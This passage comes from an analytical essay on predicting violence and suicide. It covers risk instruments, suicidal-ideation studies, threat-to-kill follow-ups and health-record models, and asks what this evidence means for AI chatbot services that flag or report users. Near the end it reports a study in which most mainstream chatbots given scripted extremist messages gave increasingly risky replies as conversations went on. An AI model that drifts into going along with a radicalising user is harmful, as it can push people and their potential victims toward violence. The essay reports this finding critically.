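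The tree's AUC was 0.82, but the researchers had built it to fit these 939 patients, and Mossman thinks it would almost certainly do worse on new ones. The team later turned the method into software called Classification of Violence Risk. *Violent Recidivism* (Nilsson, Wallinius and colleagues, 2011) found no evidence that the software was better than other instruments. It also notes that 27.5% of the MacArthur patients were violent over a full year, but that patients who did not abuse alcohol or drugs were no more violent than their neighbours.

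In *Use of risk assessment instruments to predict violence and antisocial behaviour*, Fazel, Singh and colleagues (2012) reviewed the nine most commonly used instruments. They combined 73 samples, totaling nearly 25,000 people from 13 countries, and got much of the data directly from the original researchers. Almost a quarter of these people offended again over an average of about four years. The instruments designed to predict violence had a median AUC of 0.72.

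When Fazel and colleagues counted both moderate and high scores as predictions of violence, these instruments correctly identified 92% of the people who became violent (sensitivity) but only 36% of those who did not (specificity). The median positive predictive value was 41%, nine percentage points above the samples' median base rate of 32%. At this sensitivity and specificity, a moderate or high score multiplies the odds of violence by only about 1.4. In a group where 1% will be violent, it would raise a person's estimated risk from 1% to about 1.4%.

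The instruments were more useful for identifying people at low risk. Of the people they rated low risk, 91% did not become violent. The review therefore recommends considering the instruments for screening out low-risk people, and warns against using them as the only basis for detaining or releasing someone.

Even a low score may not help a clinician decide what to do. Mossman imagines an instrument with an AUC of 0.83, better than most real ones, that divides patients into one group with a 50% risk of serious violence and another with a 10% risk. Most clinicians would take precautions with both groups. He suggests that few would want to tell the jury in a *Tarasoff* lawsuit that they had done nothing because the risk was only one in ten.

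These instruments rank people about as well as the scores doctors use to predict heart disease. The Framingham score, for example, has had AUCs between 0.57 and 0.86 in different studies. But whether an AUC is high enough depends on the decision it informs. Fazel and colleagues point out that a patient with a misleading heart score may take an unnecessary pill, while one with a misleading violence score may lose his freedom. They add that the danger to potential victims could justify accepting more false alarms.

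More recent evidence is no more encouraging. Ogonah and colleagues examined 36 instruments in studies covering 10,460 people. Four violence predictions had enough good data to combine, and their average AUCs ranged from 0.64 to 0.72. The HCR-20 and the VRAG both scored 0.69. The HCR-20's ten historical items scored 0.72 on their own, so the other ten may add little, although the difference could be due to chance.

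Of the 50 studies, 49 were rated at high risk of bias. Most reported only an AUC, without sensitivity or specificity. Only one checked calibration, meaning whether about 20% of the people given a 20% risk turn out to be violent. An AUC can't show this because it measures only how well an instrument ranks people by risk, and an instrument can rank people correctly while giving every one of them the wrong probability.

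Machine-learning models have higher reported accuracy on average. Watts, de Azevedo Cardoso and colleagues (2022), in *Predicting criminal and violent outcomes in psychiatry*, combined nine studies and found an AUC of 0.82, with sensitivity and specificity both around 73%. However, several of the nine models classified patients by offences they had already committed rather than predicting future ones, and few had been tested on patients from other places. Watts and colleagues call the available models preliminary.

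### The OxMIV study

*Assessing violence risk in first-episode psychosis* (Whiting, Mallett and colleagues, 2023) compared the Oxford Mental Illness and Violence tool (OxMIV) with ordinary clinicians on the same patients. The study included 1,145 people aged 14 to 65 whom two English services had assessed for early psychosis, in which people lose touch with reality. OxMIV uses 16 facts, such as age, sex, past violent crime and drug misuse, and takes a few minutes to complete.

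The researchers filled it in afterwards from medical records, and noted whether the clinician at the time had identified a risk of violence. They counted patients as violent if, in the following 12 months, police recorded them committing a violent offence or their health records described an incident that involved a weapon or an injury. 131 patients, or 11%, met this definition.

OxMIV marked patients as high risk if it put their chance of violence at 10% or more. At that cut-off its sensitivity was 71% and its specificity 66%. The clinicians had a sensitivity of 40% and a specificity of 89%. In whole patients, this works out roughly as follows:

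| Of 1,145 patients | OxMIV | Clinicians |
|---|---|---|
| Violent, marked as high risk | 93 | 52 |
| Violent, missed | 38 | 79 |
| Not violent, marked as high risk | 345 | 115 |
| Not violent, left unmarked | 669 | 899 |
| Share of marked patients who were violent | 93 of 438, or 21% | 52 of 167, or 31% |

The clinicians missed 60% of the patients who became violent. OxMIV missed far fewer but produced three times as many false alarms. Whiting and colleagues conclude that OxMIV could improve on unstructured judgment, mainly because of its higher sensitivity.

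Much of that advantage comes from the choice of cut-off. If the scores of violent and non-violent patients follow bell curves of equal width, the clinicians' results correspond to an AUC of about 0.75, the same as OxMIV's. By this estimate, the clinicians were about as good as OxMIV at telling violent patients from non-violent ones, but needed stronger evidence before they recorded a risk. Mossman used similar curves to estimate AUCs from yes-or-no judgments. The estimate here depends on how well the curves fit the actual scores.

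Which of them did better therefore depends on how bad a false alarm is compared with missing a violent patient. If a miss is nine times as bad, so that each violent patient found adds nine points and each false alarm subtracts one, OxMIV scores 492 and the clinicians 353. If a miss is only four times as bad, OxMIV scores 27 at the same cut-off and the clinicians 93. The researchers could raise OxMIV's cut-off to suit the second case, and they found that it did better than the clinicians across a range of such weightings. They recommend it for deciding who should be offered help that does no harm, but that recommendation does not extend to deciding whom to report.

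Knowing about past violence would have been nearly as useful as either. Of the 103 patients with a previous violent crime on record, 36 (35%) were violent within the year. The clinicians identified a risk in only about half of the patients with such a history. But relying on this history alone would have identified only about a quarter of the 131 patients who became violent, since most had no violent crime on record.

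The study also shows that an instrument can be less accurate when it is used on new people. OxMIV's designers built it in Sweden, where its AUC was 0.89. In England the AUC fell to 0.75, and the original version predicted less than a fifth of the violence that occurred. This was partly because the English study defined violence more broadly. Whiting's team corrected the estimates by adjusting one number in the formula, but they could do this only because they knew how many of their patients had been violent.

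None of these studies tested predictions of murder, which is far rarer than the assaults they counted. Patients marked by OxMIV had roughly double the odds of violence. If one in 10,000 patients like these would kill someone within a year, and OxMIV predicted killings as well as it predicts violence, about two in 10,000 of the patients it marked would kill someone in that time.

### Whether treatment makes good predictions look wrong

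Clinicians can object that these figures are unfair to them. If a doctor correctly judges a patient dangerous and prevents an attack by treating him, researchers count the prediction as a false alarm, so more effective treatment makes the doctor's predictions look less accurate.

Treatment could have made the clinicians in the OxMIV study look less accurate than they were. They identified a risk in 167 patients, and 52 of these (31%) were violent. If treatment had prevented half of the violence in this group, 104 patients would have been violent without it, and the clinicians would have been right in 62% of cases. If it had prevented a quarter, they would have been right in 42%.

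The objection is much weaker against the instrument, because the researchers calculated the OxMIV scores later and nobody treated these patients on the basis of them. Ordinary care may still have prevented violence by some of the 345 patients counted as false alarms. But if it had done so for even half of them, services would have stopped about 173 patients from becoming violent, more than the 131 who did.

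Evidence that treatment prevents violence on this scale is limited. Of the patients the English services took on after the assessment, 10% were violent, compared with 15% of those they did not take on. The Swedish study by Nilsson and colleagues followed 99 serious offenders for about five years. Of those sent to psychiatric care, 11% were convicted of violence again, compared with 28% of those sent to prison, even though the psychiatric group had spent about twice as long at liberty. Treatment may explain both gaps, but the services and courts chose who went into each group, so the groups may have differed from the start.

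Fazel and colleagues looked for indirect evidence that preventing violence makes correct predictions look wrong. Clinicians can act on high scores in studies that assess people and then follow them, but not in studies that score old records. If prevention were hiding many correct predictions, instruments should look less accurate in the first kind of study, but Fazel and colleagues found no difference. They accept that only clinical trials could settle the question.

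In 2015, Coid, Kallis and colleagues knew of only one randomised trial of structured judgment, and it had not shown a reduction in violence. In *Identifying Causal Risk Factors for Violence among Discharged Patients*, they suggest that clinicians may be targeting the wrong things. They followed 409 patients released into the community from secure hospitals in England and Wales, scoring them with the HCR-20 before release and again after six and twelve months.

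The scores for a patient's present state, which include violent thoughts and emotional instability, predicted violence in the next six months with an AUC of 0.67. For violence in the same six months as the score, the AUC was 0.82. The second figure is partly inflated, since staff who know that a patient has attacked someone are likely to rate him as more unstable. But Coid and colleagues also plausibly suggest that the figures differ because such states come and go. A patient who is dangerous in March may be calm by August, and a clinician who judged him correctly in March will seem to have been wrong.

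The Baxstrom patients provide some evidence here because the court moved them out of maximum security regardless of their doctors' opinions. Maximum-security detention therefore cannot explain why so few were violent afterwards. However, about half remained in ordinary hospitals, where staff could still have prevented some attacks.

Unrecorded violence is a better-documented reason to doubt that some false alarms were false. In the OxMIV study, police records alone would have missed 33 of the 131 violent patients, and health records alone would have missed 55. Lidz and colleagues found more violence than earlier researchers because they also asked patients and people who knew them. Yet 47 of the 50 studies that Ogonah and colleagues reviewed relied on new offences as their outcome. Some of the people these studies counted as non-violent probably hurt someone without being caught.

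### What a group's rate says about one person

About 21% of the patients OxMIV marks will be violent, but it can't identify which ones. In 2007 Stephen Hart, Christine Michie and David Cooke raised a different objection, arguing that this limitation makes such instruments close to useless in individual cases. They applied a standard formula for the margin of error around a percentage to a "group" of one person. Whiting and colleagues give a range of 19% to 24% for the patients OxMIV marked, but this method gives a range of about 1% to 87% for a single patient from that group.

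Critics, including the VRAG's designers, replied that the calculation misuses the formula, which estimates how far a rate observed in a sample may be from the true rate in a larger population. With a sample of one, the range is very wide however good the instrument is. The same reasoning would make it meaningless for a doctor to tell a patient that an operation has a 2% risk of death. The patient will either die or survive, but the figure still helps him decide whether to have the operation.

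The critics are right about the formula, but estimating one patient's risk is still difficult because every patient belongs to many groups at once. In the OxMIV study, the rate of violence was 11% among all patients, 21% among those the instrument flagged, 31% among those the clinicians were worried about, and 35% among those with a previous violent crime. For a man who belongs to all four groups, a clinician would want to know the rate among patients who share all these features, but the more features she includes, the fewer patients there are to estimate it from.

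Fazel and colleagues think risk instruments can sort people roughly into groups but cannot safely determine what one person will do. Watts and colleagues also say that group-based estimates are poor at predicting what individuals will do, and they hope machine learning will do better.

How much false positives matter depends on what someone does with the estimate. A service can reasonably offer extra appointments to everyone OxMIV flags, even though 79% of them would not have been violent, because the appointments may help them anyway. But someone who tells the police that a particular patient is going to attack, based on an OxMIV flag, would be wrong about four times in five.

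## How accurately suicide can be predicted

Suicide is much rarer than violence among psychiatric patients. In the OxMIV study, 11% of patients committed violence within a year. *Machine learning algorithms and their predictive accuracy for suicide and self-harm* (Spittal, Guo and colleagues, 2025) puts the risk of suicide at about 0.5% in the year after a patient leaves a psychiatric hospital. If a tool predicted suicide as well as OxMIV predicts violence, about 1% of the patients it flagged would die by suicide in that year, so 99 out of 100 warnings would be false alarms.

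The known risk factors are also far more common than suicide. Researchers' formulas include a previous attempt more often than any other factor, but only about 2% of people whom hospitals treat for self-harm die by suicide within a year. *Suicidal Thoughts and Behaviors Among Adults Aged ≥18 Years* (Ivey-Stephenson, Crosby and colleagues, 2022) reports that 45,861 adults in the United States died by suicide in 2019, while about 381,000 went to an emergency department with self-inflicted injuries and survived.

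### Pokorny's veterans

The psychiatrist Alex Pokorny reported the classic test in *Prediction of suicide in psychiatric patients* (1983). He assessed 4,800 patients as they entered a veterans' hospital in Houston, using most of the measures that earlier researchers had linked to suicide. According to *Pokorny's complaint* (Nielssen, Wallace and Large, 2017), he rated 803 patients as high risk, and 30 of them (3.7%) died by suicide in the next five years, compared with 37 of the other 3,997 (0.9%).

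The high-risk patients were four times as likely as the others to kill themselves, so the rating had some predictive value. But it produced 773 false alarms and missed more than half of the suicides. Pokorny could have accepted missing half of the suicides if there had been no false alarms. He tried single questions, combined scores and statistical formulas, and none worked well enough to use.

At his hospital, about 0.5% of psychiatric patients killed themselves each year. He also calculated that if a nearly perfect test, with 99% sensitivity and 99% specificity, were used on these patients, only a third of those it flagged would die by suicide within the year. With a more realistic sensitivity of 50% and specificity of 90%, about 2% would.

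### Fifty years of risk factors and scales

In *Risk factors for suicidal thoughts and behaviors* (2017), Joseph Franklin, Jessica Ribeiro and colleagues combined 365 studies from fifty years of research and found that prediction was only slightly better than chance and had not improved over that time. For suicide attempts, no category of risk factor had an AUC above 0.61, according to *Development and validation of the Durham Risk Score*. However, most of the studies tested one factor at a time, while clinicians normally consider several together.

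Combining factors helps somewhat. *Meta-Analysis of Longitudinal Cohort Studies of Suicide Risk Assessment among Psychiatric Patients* (Large, Kaneson and colleagues, 2016) examined 37 studies that used at least two factors to pick out a high-risk group. Over about five years, 5.5% of high-risk patients and 0.9% of the others died by suicide. The high-risk group included 56% of the patients who died by suicide (sensitivity), and the lower-risk group included 79% of those who did not (specificity). Formulas with more factors did no better than simpler ones, and newer studies did no better than older ones.

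These figures may overstate how accurately suicide can be predicted, because Large and colleagues found signs that studies with weak results had gone unpublished. They also found no study that followed patients for less than a month, and none that tested the informal judgment clinicians use every day, so their review doesn't show whether a psychiatrist can tell that a patient will die by suicide that night.

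*Predicting suicidal behaviours using clinical instruments* (Carter, Milner and colleagues, 2018) reviewed 70 studies of scales and biological tests and also found a positive predictive value of 5.5% for suicide. For self-harm it was 26% overall and 16% in the best-conducted studies. About 16% of all hospital-treated self-harm patients harm themselves again within a year, so a high score in those studies may have added very little information about a patient's risk.

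A scale can identify nearly everyone who will die by suicide if it flags nearly everyone as at risk. *Accuracy of risk scales for predicting repeat self-harm and suicide* compared four scales on 3,962 emergency patients who had harmed themselves, 18 of whom died by suicide within six months. The Manchester Self-Harm Rule flagged 16 of the 18, but also 89% of the survivors. A modified SAD PERSONS scale flagged far fewer people and rated 15 of the 18 as low risk.

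The same caution applies to a famous result in *Relationship Between Hopelessness and Ultimate Suicide*. Of 1,958 outpatients, 17 later killed themselves, and a questionnaire about hopelessness had identified 16 of them. The patients it marked as high-risk were 11 times as likely to die by suicide as the rest. Together, these figures imply that it marked about 1,160 people, or 59% of the outpatients.

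Most scales predicted repeated self-harm no better than clinicians' or patients' own ratings of the risk, and some did considerably worse, according to the University of Manchester's *Risk assessment scales, categories and tools should not be used to predict*.

### What expressed suicidal thoughts predict

An AI service usually has no medical history or clinical rating, but some users tell it that they want to die. *Association between suicidal ideation and suicide* (McHugh, Corderoy and colleagues, 2019) provides the best evidence on what such statements predict. It combined 71 studies that recorded whether people had expressed suicidal thoughts and whether they later died by suicide. The studies covered about 4.7 million people, of whom 5,811 died by suicide.

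Of the people who died by suicide, 41% had expressed suicidal thoughts when researchers or clinicians assessed them, compared with 14% of those who did not die by suicide (a specificity of 86%). The AUC was 0.68, slightly below the typical figure for instruments that predict violence. In the 29 studies that followed a group of people forward in time, only 1.7% of those who expressed suicidal thoughts died by suicide over an average of nine years.

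Most of the studies looked at psychiatric patients. The other 13 covered groups such as primary care patients, soldiers, prisoners and the general population, who are probably more like the users of a general chatbot.

| | Psychiatric patients | Other people |
|---|---|---|
| Number of studies | 58 | 13 |
| Share of those who died by suicide who had expressed suicidal thoughts | 46% | 22% |
| Share of everyone else who had expressed them | 19% | 4% |
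| Share of those who expressed them who died by suicide | 3.9% | 0.3% |

Outside psychiatry, people express suicidal thoughts less often. Someone saying they want to die therefore stands out more, but the absence of such a statement is even less reassuring.

Suppose a service has a million users and 100 of them will die by suicide within a year, about the rate Spittal and colleagues use for the general population. If the figures in the right-hand column applied to these users, 22 of the 100 would have expressed suicidal thoughts, and so would about 40,000 users who would not die by suicide that year. Someone who expressed such thoughts would have about a 1 in 1,800 chance of dying by suicide within the year. Using the odds ratio McHugh and colleagues give for these groups instead lowers the estimate to about 1 in 2,900.

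Both figures are rough. McHugh and colleagues found that sensitivity ranged from 0% to 97% across studies. All the studies date from 2017 or earlier, before people confided in AI chatbots, and many followed people for years.

A stated plan is a stronger sign of suicide risk than a suicidal thought. In the four studies that recorded plans or threats, people who had expressed one had 8.5 times the odds of suicide. In the 65 studies that did not specify how serious the thoughts were, the odds were 3.2 times as high for people who had expressed them. If the yearly risk is 1 in 10,000, multiplying it by 8.5 raises it to only about 1 in 1,200.

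### People who had said nothing

About 60% of the people who died by suicide had not expressed suicidal thoughts at the earlier assessment, and among those assessed outside psychiatry the figure was nearly 80%. Nineteen of the 71 studies used a structured method, such as a questionnaire, to ask about suicidal thoughts, so some of these people had denied having them. In other studies, a clinician may never have raised the subject.

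People who deny suicidal thoughts may be hiding them, as Pokorny recognised, or may not have them yet. McHugh and colleagues think many of those who died became suicidal only later, because such thoughts can come and go quickly and the follow-ups were long. A promise of confidentiality might persuade people to disclose thoughts they are hiding, but it can't help identify those who will only become suicidal later.

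This may give an AI service one advantage over a clinic, because someone who uses a chatbot every day could mention suicidal thoughts within hours of first having them, while a patient might not see a doctor for months. McHugh and colleagues leave open whether statements made closer to the time would predict suicide better.

They still want clinicians to ask about suicide because they think the answer shows how distressed a patient is, even though it does little to predict whether the patient will die.

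### Machine learning on health records

Franklin and Ribeiro blamed the poor results of the past fifty years on researchers testing one factor at a time. In a summary of their review, they argued that suicide has so many interacting causes that only a formula combining hundreds of factors could predict it. They said an algorithm they had developed with Colin Walsh predicted suicidal behaviour with about 90% accuracy.

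Much of that algorithm's apparent success comes from how common suicide attempts were among the patients studied. In the comparison Spittal and colleagues used, 63% of the 5,167 patients had attempted suicide, and the rest had injured themselves by accident or without meaning to die. The algorithm's sensitivity was 98% and its specificity 58%. If a test with the same sensitivity and specificity were used in a general population where 1.5% of people harm themselves each year, about 3.5% of the people it flagged would do so.

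In 2019, Bradley Belsher and colleagues reviewed 64 suicide prediction models and found that most ranked patients well by risk. But for most of the models that predicted death by suicide, no more than 1% of the people flagged as high risk died by suicide.

Spittal and colleagues reviewed 53 later and earlier machine-learning studies, which covered 35 million records. Models that predicted suicide had a sensitivity of 45% and a specificity of 95%, so a warning multiplied a person's odds of suicide by about ten. That is much more than the older scales achieved, but how useful it is depends on who the model is screening:

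| What the model predicts within a year | Base rate | Chance that a warning is right |
|---|---|---|
| Suicide in the general population | 0.01% | 0.1% |
| Suicide after leaving a psychiatric hospital | 0.5% | 5% |
| Suicide after hospital treatment for self-harm | 2% | 17% |
| Further self-harm after hospital treatment for self-harm | 16% | 66% |

Predicting an imminent act is harder still, because fewer people act in a shorter period. About 6.5% of patients harm themselves in the year after leaving a psychiatric hospital, but only 2.1% in the first four weeks. If a warning from a better model multiplied a patient's odds of self-harm by 20, it would be right 58% of the time over the year and 30% over the four weeks.

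One of the models, which Simon and colleagues published in 2018, ranked patients well but predicted individual suicides poorly. It scored patients who had visited American mental health specialists. The top 5% of scores accounted for 48% of the suicides in the next 90 days, so a health system that could help only one patient in twenty would do far better using the model than choosing at random. Yet only about 0.3% of those top scores were followed by a suicide. Similarly, *Suicide risk assessment among psychiatric inpatients* found an AUC of 0.83 for risk categories, but only about one in 230 high-risk patients died by suicide.

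Spittal and colleagues may be too harsh in concluding that the algorithms are no more accurate than the old scales. Their review includes TransformEHR, a 2025 model tested on veterans who had been psychiatric inpatients, much like Pokorny's patients. Both identified about 45% of the suicides, but TransformEHR wrongly flagged fewer than 4% of the other patients, while Pokorny wrongly flagged 16%. The comparison is imperfect, since Pokorny followed his patients for five years and the newer study covered only 180 days. The shorter period also helps explain why only 1.6% of TransformEHR's warnings were correct.

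Seyedsalehi, Bailey and colleagues (2025) are more hopeful in *Prediction models for self-harm and suicide*. They identified 167 models, including older statistical ones, and singled out five that performed well on new groups of patients. The median AUC in such tests was 0.81, but researchers had tested only 8% of the models this way, and nearly all of the studies had serious flaws, such as too few patients.

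### Why NICE advises against risk scores

*Self-harm* (2022), a clinical guideline for England from the National Institute for Health and Care Excellence (NICE), tells professionals not to use risk tools or scales to predict suicide or further self-harm, or to decide who gets treatment and who can go home. It also advises against sorting patients into low, medium and high risk. It recommends that professionals instead ask what each patient needs and how to keep them safe.

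One worry was that a low score could become a reason to refuse care. The University of Nottingham links the guideline to a national inquiry into suicides between 2009 and 2019. Among people who had been in contact with mental health services in the week before they died, staff had classed 80% as low risk. This doesn't prove that the ratings were useless. If staff had classed 95% of all their patients as low risk, the other 5% would have accounted for a fifth of these deaths.

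In *Clinical guidelines on self-harm and suicide prevention*, Seyedsalehi and Fazel (2026) object that NICE's evidence review included only two studies, neither of which tested whether using a tool changed what happened to patients. The committee relied mainly on its members' experience. In 2025 NHS England extended the advice to all mental health practitioners without a new review of the evidence. Seyedsalehi and Fazel still want trials before hospitals adopt the tools. One trial is under way in three American health systems to see whether a prediction model reduces suicide attempts.

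Both sides have a stake in the dispute. Fazel helped develop some of the tools he defends. Nav Kapur, who worked on both Carter's and Spittal's reviews, chaired an earlier NICE guideline on self-harm.

### When a weak prediction is good enough

A weak prediction of suicide can justify cheap, harmless help, just as a flag from OxMIV can justify extra appointments. Carter and colleagues would require a very high positive predictive value before a patient was forced into hospital, but would accept a lower one for a short, effective treatment that is unlikely to hurt people who didn't need it.

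Spittal and colleagues describe a simulation in which, at 95% specificity, a programme of contacting patients and following up could be worth its cost if the test caught as few as 17% of cases. Cognitive behavioural therapy would need a test that caught 36%. The models in Spittal and colleagues' review caught about 45%, so on average they would meet both thresholds. But the researchers caution that more than half of the people who go on to harm themselves would miss out on help because the model had rated them low risk.

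Nielssen and colleagues go further, seeing no good reason to keep a harmless, effective treatment from low-risk patients, who are still much more likely to kill themselves than the general public. This is persuasive for a psychiatric hospital that can treat everyone, but less so when a treatment is scarce, or for a chatbot used mostly by people at no special risk, who would soon learn to ignore a crisis number that appeared under every answer.

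In the example of a million users, a chatbot that gave a crisis number to everyone who expressed suicidal thoughts would show it to about 40,000 people in a year. If this prevented one in ten of the 22 deaths expected in that group, it would save about two lives. Most of the others would spend a few seconds reading the number. Sending the police to the same 40,000 people would be far harder to justify, which supports OpenAI's decision to treat self-harm differently from threats to others. The other 78 people who would die had not expressed suicidal thoughts, so they would see the number only if the service also displayed it regardless of what users wrote.

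## What a written threat adds, and whether software reads it better

Dozens of studies have measured how often people who express suicidal thoughts go on to die by suicide, but researchers have followed far fewer people who said they would kill someone else. When Warren, Mullen and colleagues (2007) published *Threats to kill*, the main actuarial instruments for violence did not count such a threat as a risk factor. An AI company often has little besides the user's words, so it needs to know how much a threat raises the odds of violence.

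### What people did after threatening to kill

Warren and colleagues studied the 668 adults convicted in Victoria, Australia, in 1993 and 1994 of threatening to kill. They traced 613 of them and checked police records ten years later. By then, 44% had a new conviction for a violent offence. Nineteen (3%) had killed someone, and another eight had a conviction for attempted murder.

Only five of the victims were people the killer had originally threatened, so a warning of the kind *Tarasoff* calls for would have reached the right person in about a quarter of these killings. Sixteen of the 613 threateners died by suicide, almost as many as killed someone else. Warren and colleagues also describe a follow-up from the 1960s of 100 psychiatric patients who had threatened to kill. Within five years, three had committed homicide and four had killed themselves. OpenAI handles suicidal users and threatening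 users separately, but some users may belong to both groups.

A much larger study, *Does Serious Offending Lead to Homicide?* (Soothill, Francis and Liu, 2008), found a lower risk of homicide. It followed 9,816 people in England and Wales after their first conviction for threatening to kill. Over about nine years, courts convicted 56 of them (0.6%) of murder or manslaughter. The study estimated that 0.8% would receive such a conviction within 20 years at liberty, roughly 24 times the rate for men in the general population (about 1 in 3,000). The English study left out anyone who had already killed, which may explain part of the gap between the two countries.

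People convicted of arson or blackmail had the same 0.8% risk. Much of the danger may therefore come from being someone who commits serious crimes, rather than from making a threat. But a threat may add to the risk. After the researchers adjusted for age, sex and criminal record, people whose first serious offence was a threat to kill had about a 55% higher risk of homicide than those whose first was arson.

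These groups differ from chatbot users. In Victoria, a threat to kill was a crime only if it frightened the victim. Surveys suggest that only about 30% of people who receive frightening threats tell the police, and the police and courts dropped some of the reported cases. For 60% of the Victorian group, the threat was a minor part of a more serious crime. Where the method was known, 87% had spoken the threat and only five people had written a letter. Most threatened someone they knew, such as a relative or partner.

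People convicted only or mainly of making a threat, and not sent to prison, are the closest match to a chatbot user. About 33% of them were violent again, compared with nearly half of those who had also committed a more serious crime. Neither study compared people who made threats with similar offenders who hadn't, so we can't tell from them how much the threat itself adds to the risk of violence.

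The studies can still give a rough idea of scale. If people who typed a threat to a chatbot killed at the same rate as people convicted in England of threatening to kill, about 1 in 2,500 would kill someone in a given year. At the rate for people convicted in Victoria, about 1 in 320 would. An ordinary man's risk of killing someone in a given year is about 1 in 60,000. A threat could therefore be a very strong warning sign and still be followed by a killing less than 1% of the time. Assault is far more common, so a company that reported threats to prevent any kind of violence would be right much more often.

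### Threats in schools

American schools provide evidence about people without criminal convictions. Many have threat assessment teams, which investigate a student's threat and decide whether it is transient, such as a joke or a flash of anger, or substantive, meaning serious enough to require protective action.

*Student attacks following a school threat assessment* (2026) covers 14,126 cases from Florida. An attack followed in 10.9% of them, but only 38 cases, or about 1 in 370, involved a serious injury. Students attacked in about a third of the cases that teams had rated substantive and in fewer than a tenth of those rated transient. In *BTAM*, a review for the research organisation CNA, Daviess (2026) compares this with a study of 166 schools in five states, where about 10% of cases led to an attempted attack. Of the 234 attempts, 57 were stopped, 102 hurt nobody and seven caused serious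 injury.

In Florida, the odds of an attack were about 1 to 8 for the average case and 1 to 2 for threats rated substantive, a fourfold increase. A high-risk OxMIV result only doubled the odds of violence among psychiatric patients. The comparison is rough, because teams step in when they rate a threat as substantive, which prevents some attacks. They also watch those students more closely, so they detect others that would have been missed. Still, it suggests that people can sort threats moderately well if they can question the student and talk to those who know him.

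These teams also make serious mistakes. In 2013 a student in the Denver area killed a classmate and himself after a school team rated him a "low-level risk". According to Daviess, the team did not consider all the available information, and nobody followed up adequately on his safety plan.

In 2,861 Virginia cases described in *School threat assessment versus suicide assessment*, the odds that a student attempted to carry out a threat were 1.5 times as high for threats of suicide as for threats against others. A company that calls the police only about threats to others therefore can't justify this by assuming that suicidal users are less likely to act, and has to argue instead that the police are the wrong people to send to them.

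### What attackers said beforehand

Other researchers start with people who carried out an attack and look back at what they had said. *A Study of the Pre-Attack Behaviors of Active Shooters* (Silver, Simons and Craun, 2018), published by the FBI, used police files to examine 63 people who carried out public shootings in the United States between 2000 and 2013. It distinguishes a threat, which the attacker makes to the target, from "leakage", which is revealing the intention to someone else.

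More than half of the shooters (56%) leaked their intent, including seven of the eight who were under 18. Of the 40 shooters who had a particular target, 22 had threatened or confronted that target beforehand, but only three had done so in writing or electronically.

Telling a chatbot about a planned attack is leakage, because the target never sees the message. This makes it a different kind of evidence from the threats in Victoria, which the victims had heard and feared. Someone planning an attack has good reason not to threaten the target, who might call the police or lock the doors, but has less reason to hide the plan from a listener who seems harmless. The risk of alerting the target may explain why earlier research on public figures, which Warren and colleagues summarise, found that violence was no more likely, or even less likely, after a threat.

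Bystanders rarely passed on what they heard, and Silver and colleagues found no case in which one told the police about leaked intent, although people did report some of the shooters for other worrying behaviour. Loyalty or disbelief would not stop software from reporting such statements, which is a real argument for having it flag them.

The 56% is a sensitivity, meaning the share of attackers who told someone beforehand. Because the sample includes only attackers, it can't show what share of people who talk about a shooting go on to commit one. Silver and colleagues warn readers not to treat the behaviours they list as predictions.

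An invented example shows how much this matters. Suppose a service has 100 million users, of whom 100 will carry out a mass shooting within a year, and 56 of those 100 reveal their plans to the chatbot. The value of such a statement then depends on how many harmless users write something similar:

| Harmless users who write something similar | Their number | Chance that someone who writes it will attack |
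|---|---|---|
| 1 in 1,000 | 100,000 | 0.06% |
| 1 in 10,000 | 10,000 | 0.6% |
| 1 in 100,000 | 1,000 | 5% |
| 1 in a million | 100 | 36% |

If all 100 attackers revealed their plans, the chance in the first row would rise only to 0.1%, so a study of how many harmless people say such things would be far more useful than another study of attackers. Attackers are also rarer than in the example. The FBI counted 30 active shootings in the United States in 2017, about one for every 11 million people.

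No study has measured how many chatbot users write threats, but frightening threats are common in ordinary life. In the crime surveys that Warren and colleagues cite, 1.5% to 2% of people said someone had threatened them in a frightening way in the past year.

Studies of averted attacks do not fill the gap. The US Secret Service examined 67 averted school attacks in a 2021 report, and most came to light because the plotters told other people. *An evaluation of completed and averted school shootings* (Winch, Alexander and colleagues, 2024) compared averted attacks with completed ones. However, people can stop a plot only if they find out about it, so plotters who talked will be overrepresented among averted attacks. Neither group includes students who talked about an attack but never planned one.

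### Whether software judges danger better

Software can read far more messages than any team of people. To show that it also judges danger better than clinicians, researchers would need to compare its ratings with what people later did. Much of the research on language models instead compares their answers with experts' opinions. In a 2025 study, researchers led by RAND's Ryan McBain asked three chatbots 30 questions about suicide, 100 times each. They compared how often the chatbots answered each question with the risk that 13 clinicians had assigned to it. The chatbots did not reliably distinguish between the intermediate levels of risk.

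Agreement with clinicians is a weak test of software, because software that copies their judgments also copies their mistakes, such as missing 60% of violent patients in the OxMIV study.

Meng, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Hierarchical machine learning model integrating clinical history and nursing observations*, did compare software's predictions with recorded acts. They studied 346 patients with schizophrenia in a Chinese hospital, 36% of whom were violent during their stay, under a definition that included raising a fist or smashing a window. The software had an AUC of 0.87, with a sensitivity of 78% and a specificity of 84%, better than most instruments clinicians use. But it used medical records and nurses' weekly ratings, and did not read anything the patients had written.

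A flag from this software multiplied the odds that a patient would be violent by nearly five. In that hospital, roughly 70% of flagged patients would therefore be violent. But like the health-record models for suicide, the software would be much less useful outside a high-risk group.

In *Radicalisation in Closed Loops*, Dukić, Vela and Venkataramakrishnan (2026) tested how ten chatbots respond to users who seem to be moving towards violence. They sent the chatbots scripted extremist messages and rated about 1,800 replies for risk on a scale from one to five. The average for mainstream chatbots rose from 1.6 at the start of a conversation to 2.1 at the end. Only Claude consistently calmed conversations down while recognising signs of radicalisation. Because the users were invented, the study can't show whether a chatbot could tell which real users would attack. But it suggests that a company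 should use separate software to look for danger, because the chatbot in the conversation may gradually go along with the user.

School monitoring software such as Gaggle is the closest working equivalent to what AI companies do. It scans what students write on school accounts and alerts staff. The Associated Press reported in 2025 that Gaggle had sent the school district in Lawrence, Kansas, more than 1,200 alerts in ten months. Staff considered almost two-thirds of them non-issues, and more than 200 of those came from homework.

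That leaves about one alert in three that staff thought was worth their attention. Staff were judging whether a message deserved a response, not whether the student would have hurt anyone, so this figure can't be compared directly with the predictions in the table above. Their judgments also don't cover the students whom Gaggle missed. If an attack followed one in ten of the remaining alerts, as it did among the Florida threat cases, fewer than 4% of all alerts would have come before an attack. The true share is probably lower, because many alerts concern self-harm or other problems.

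### What a conversation log can and cannot show

A conversation log preserves a user's exact words and when they wrote them. The shooters Silver and colleagues studied had shown an average of nearly five worrying behaviours, and people from three parts of their lives had typically noticed something. A shooter's wife might have seen his anger while a co-worker heard him talk about guns. Someone who confides in a chatbot every day might reveal all of this in one place, and might be franker with it than with anyone who knows him.

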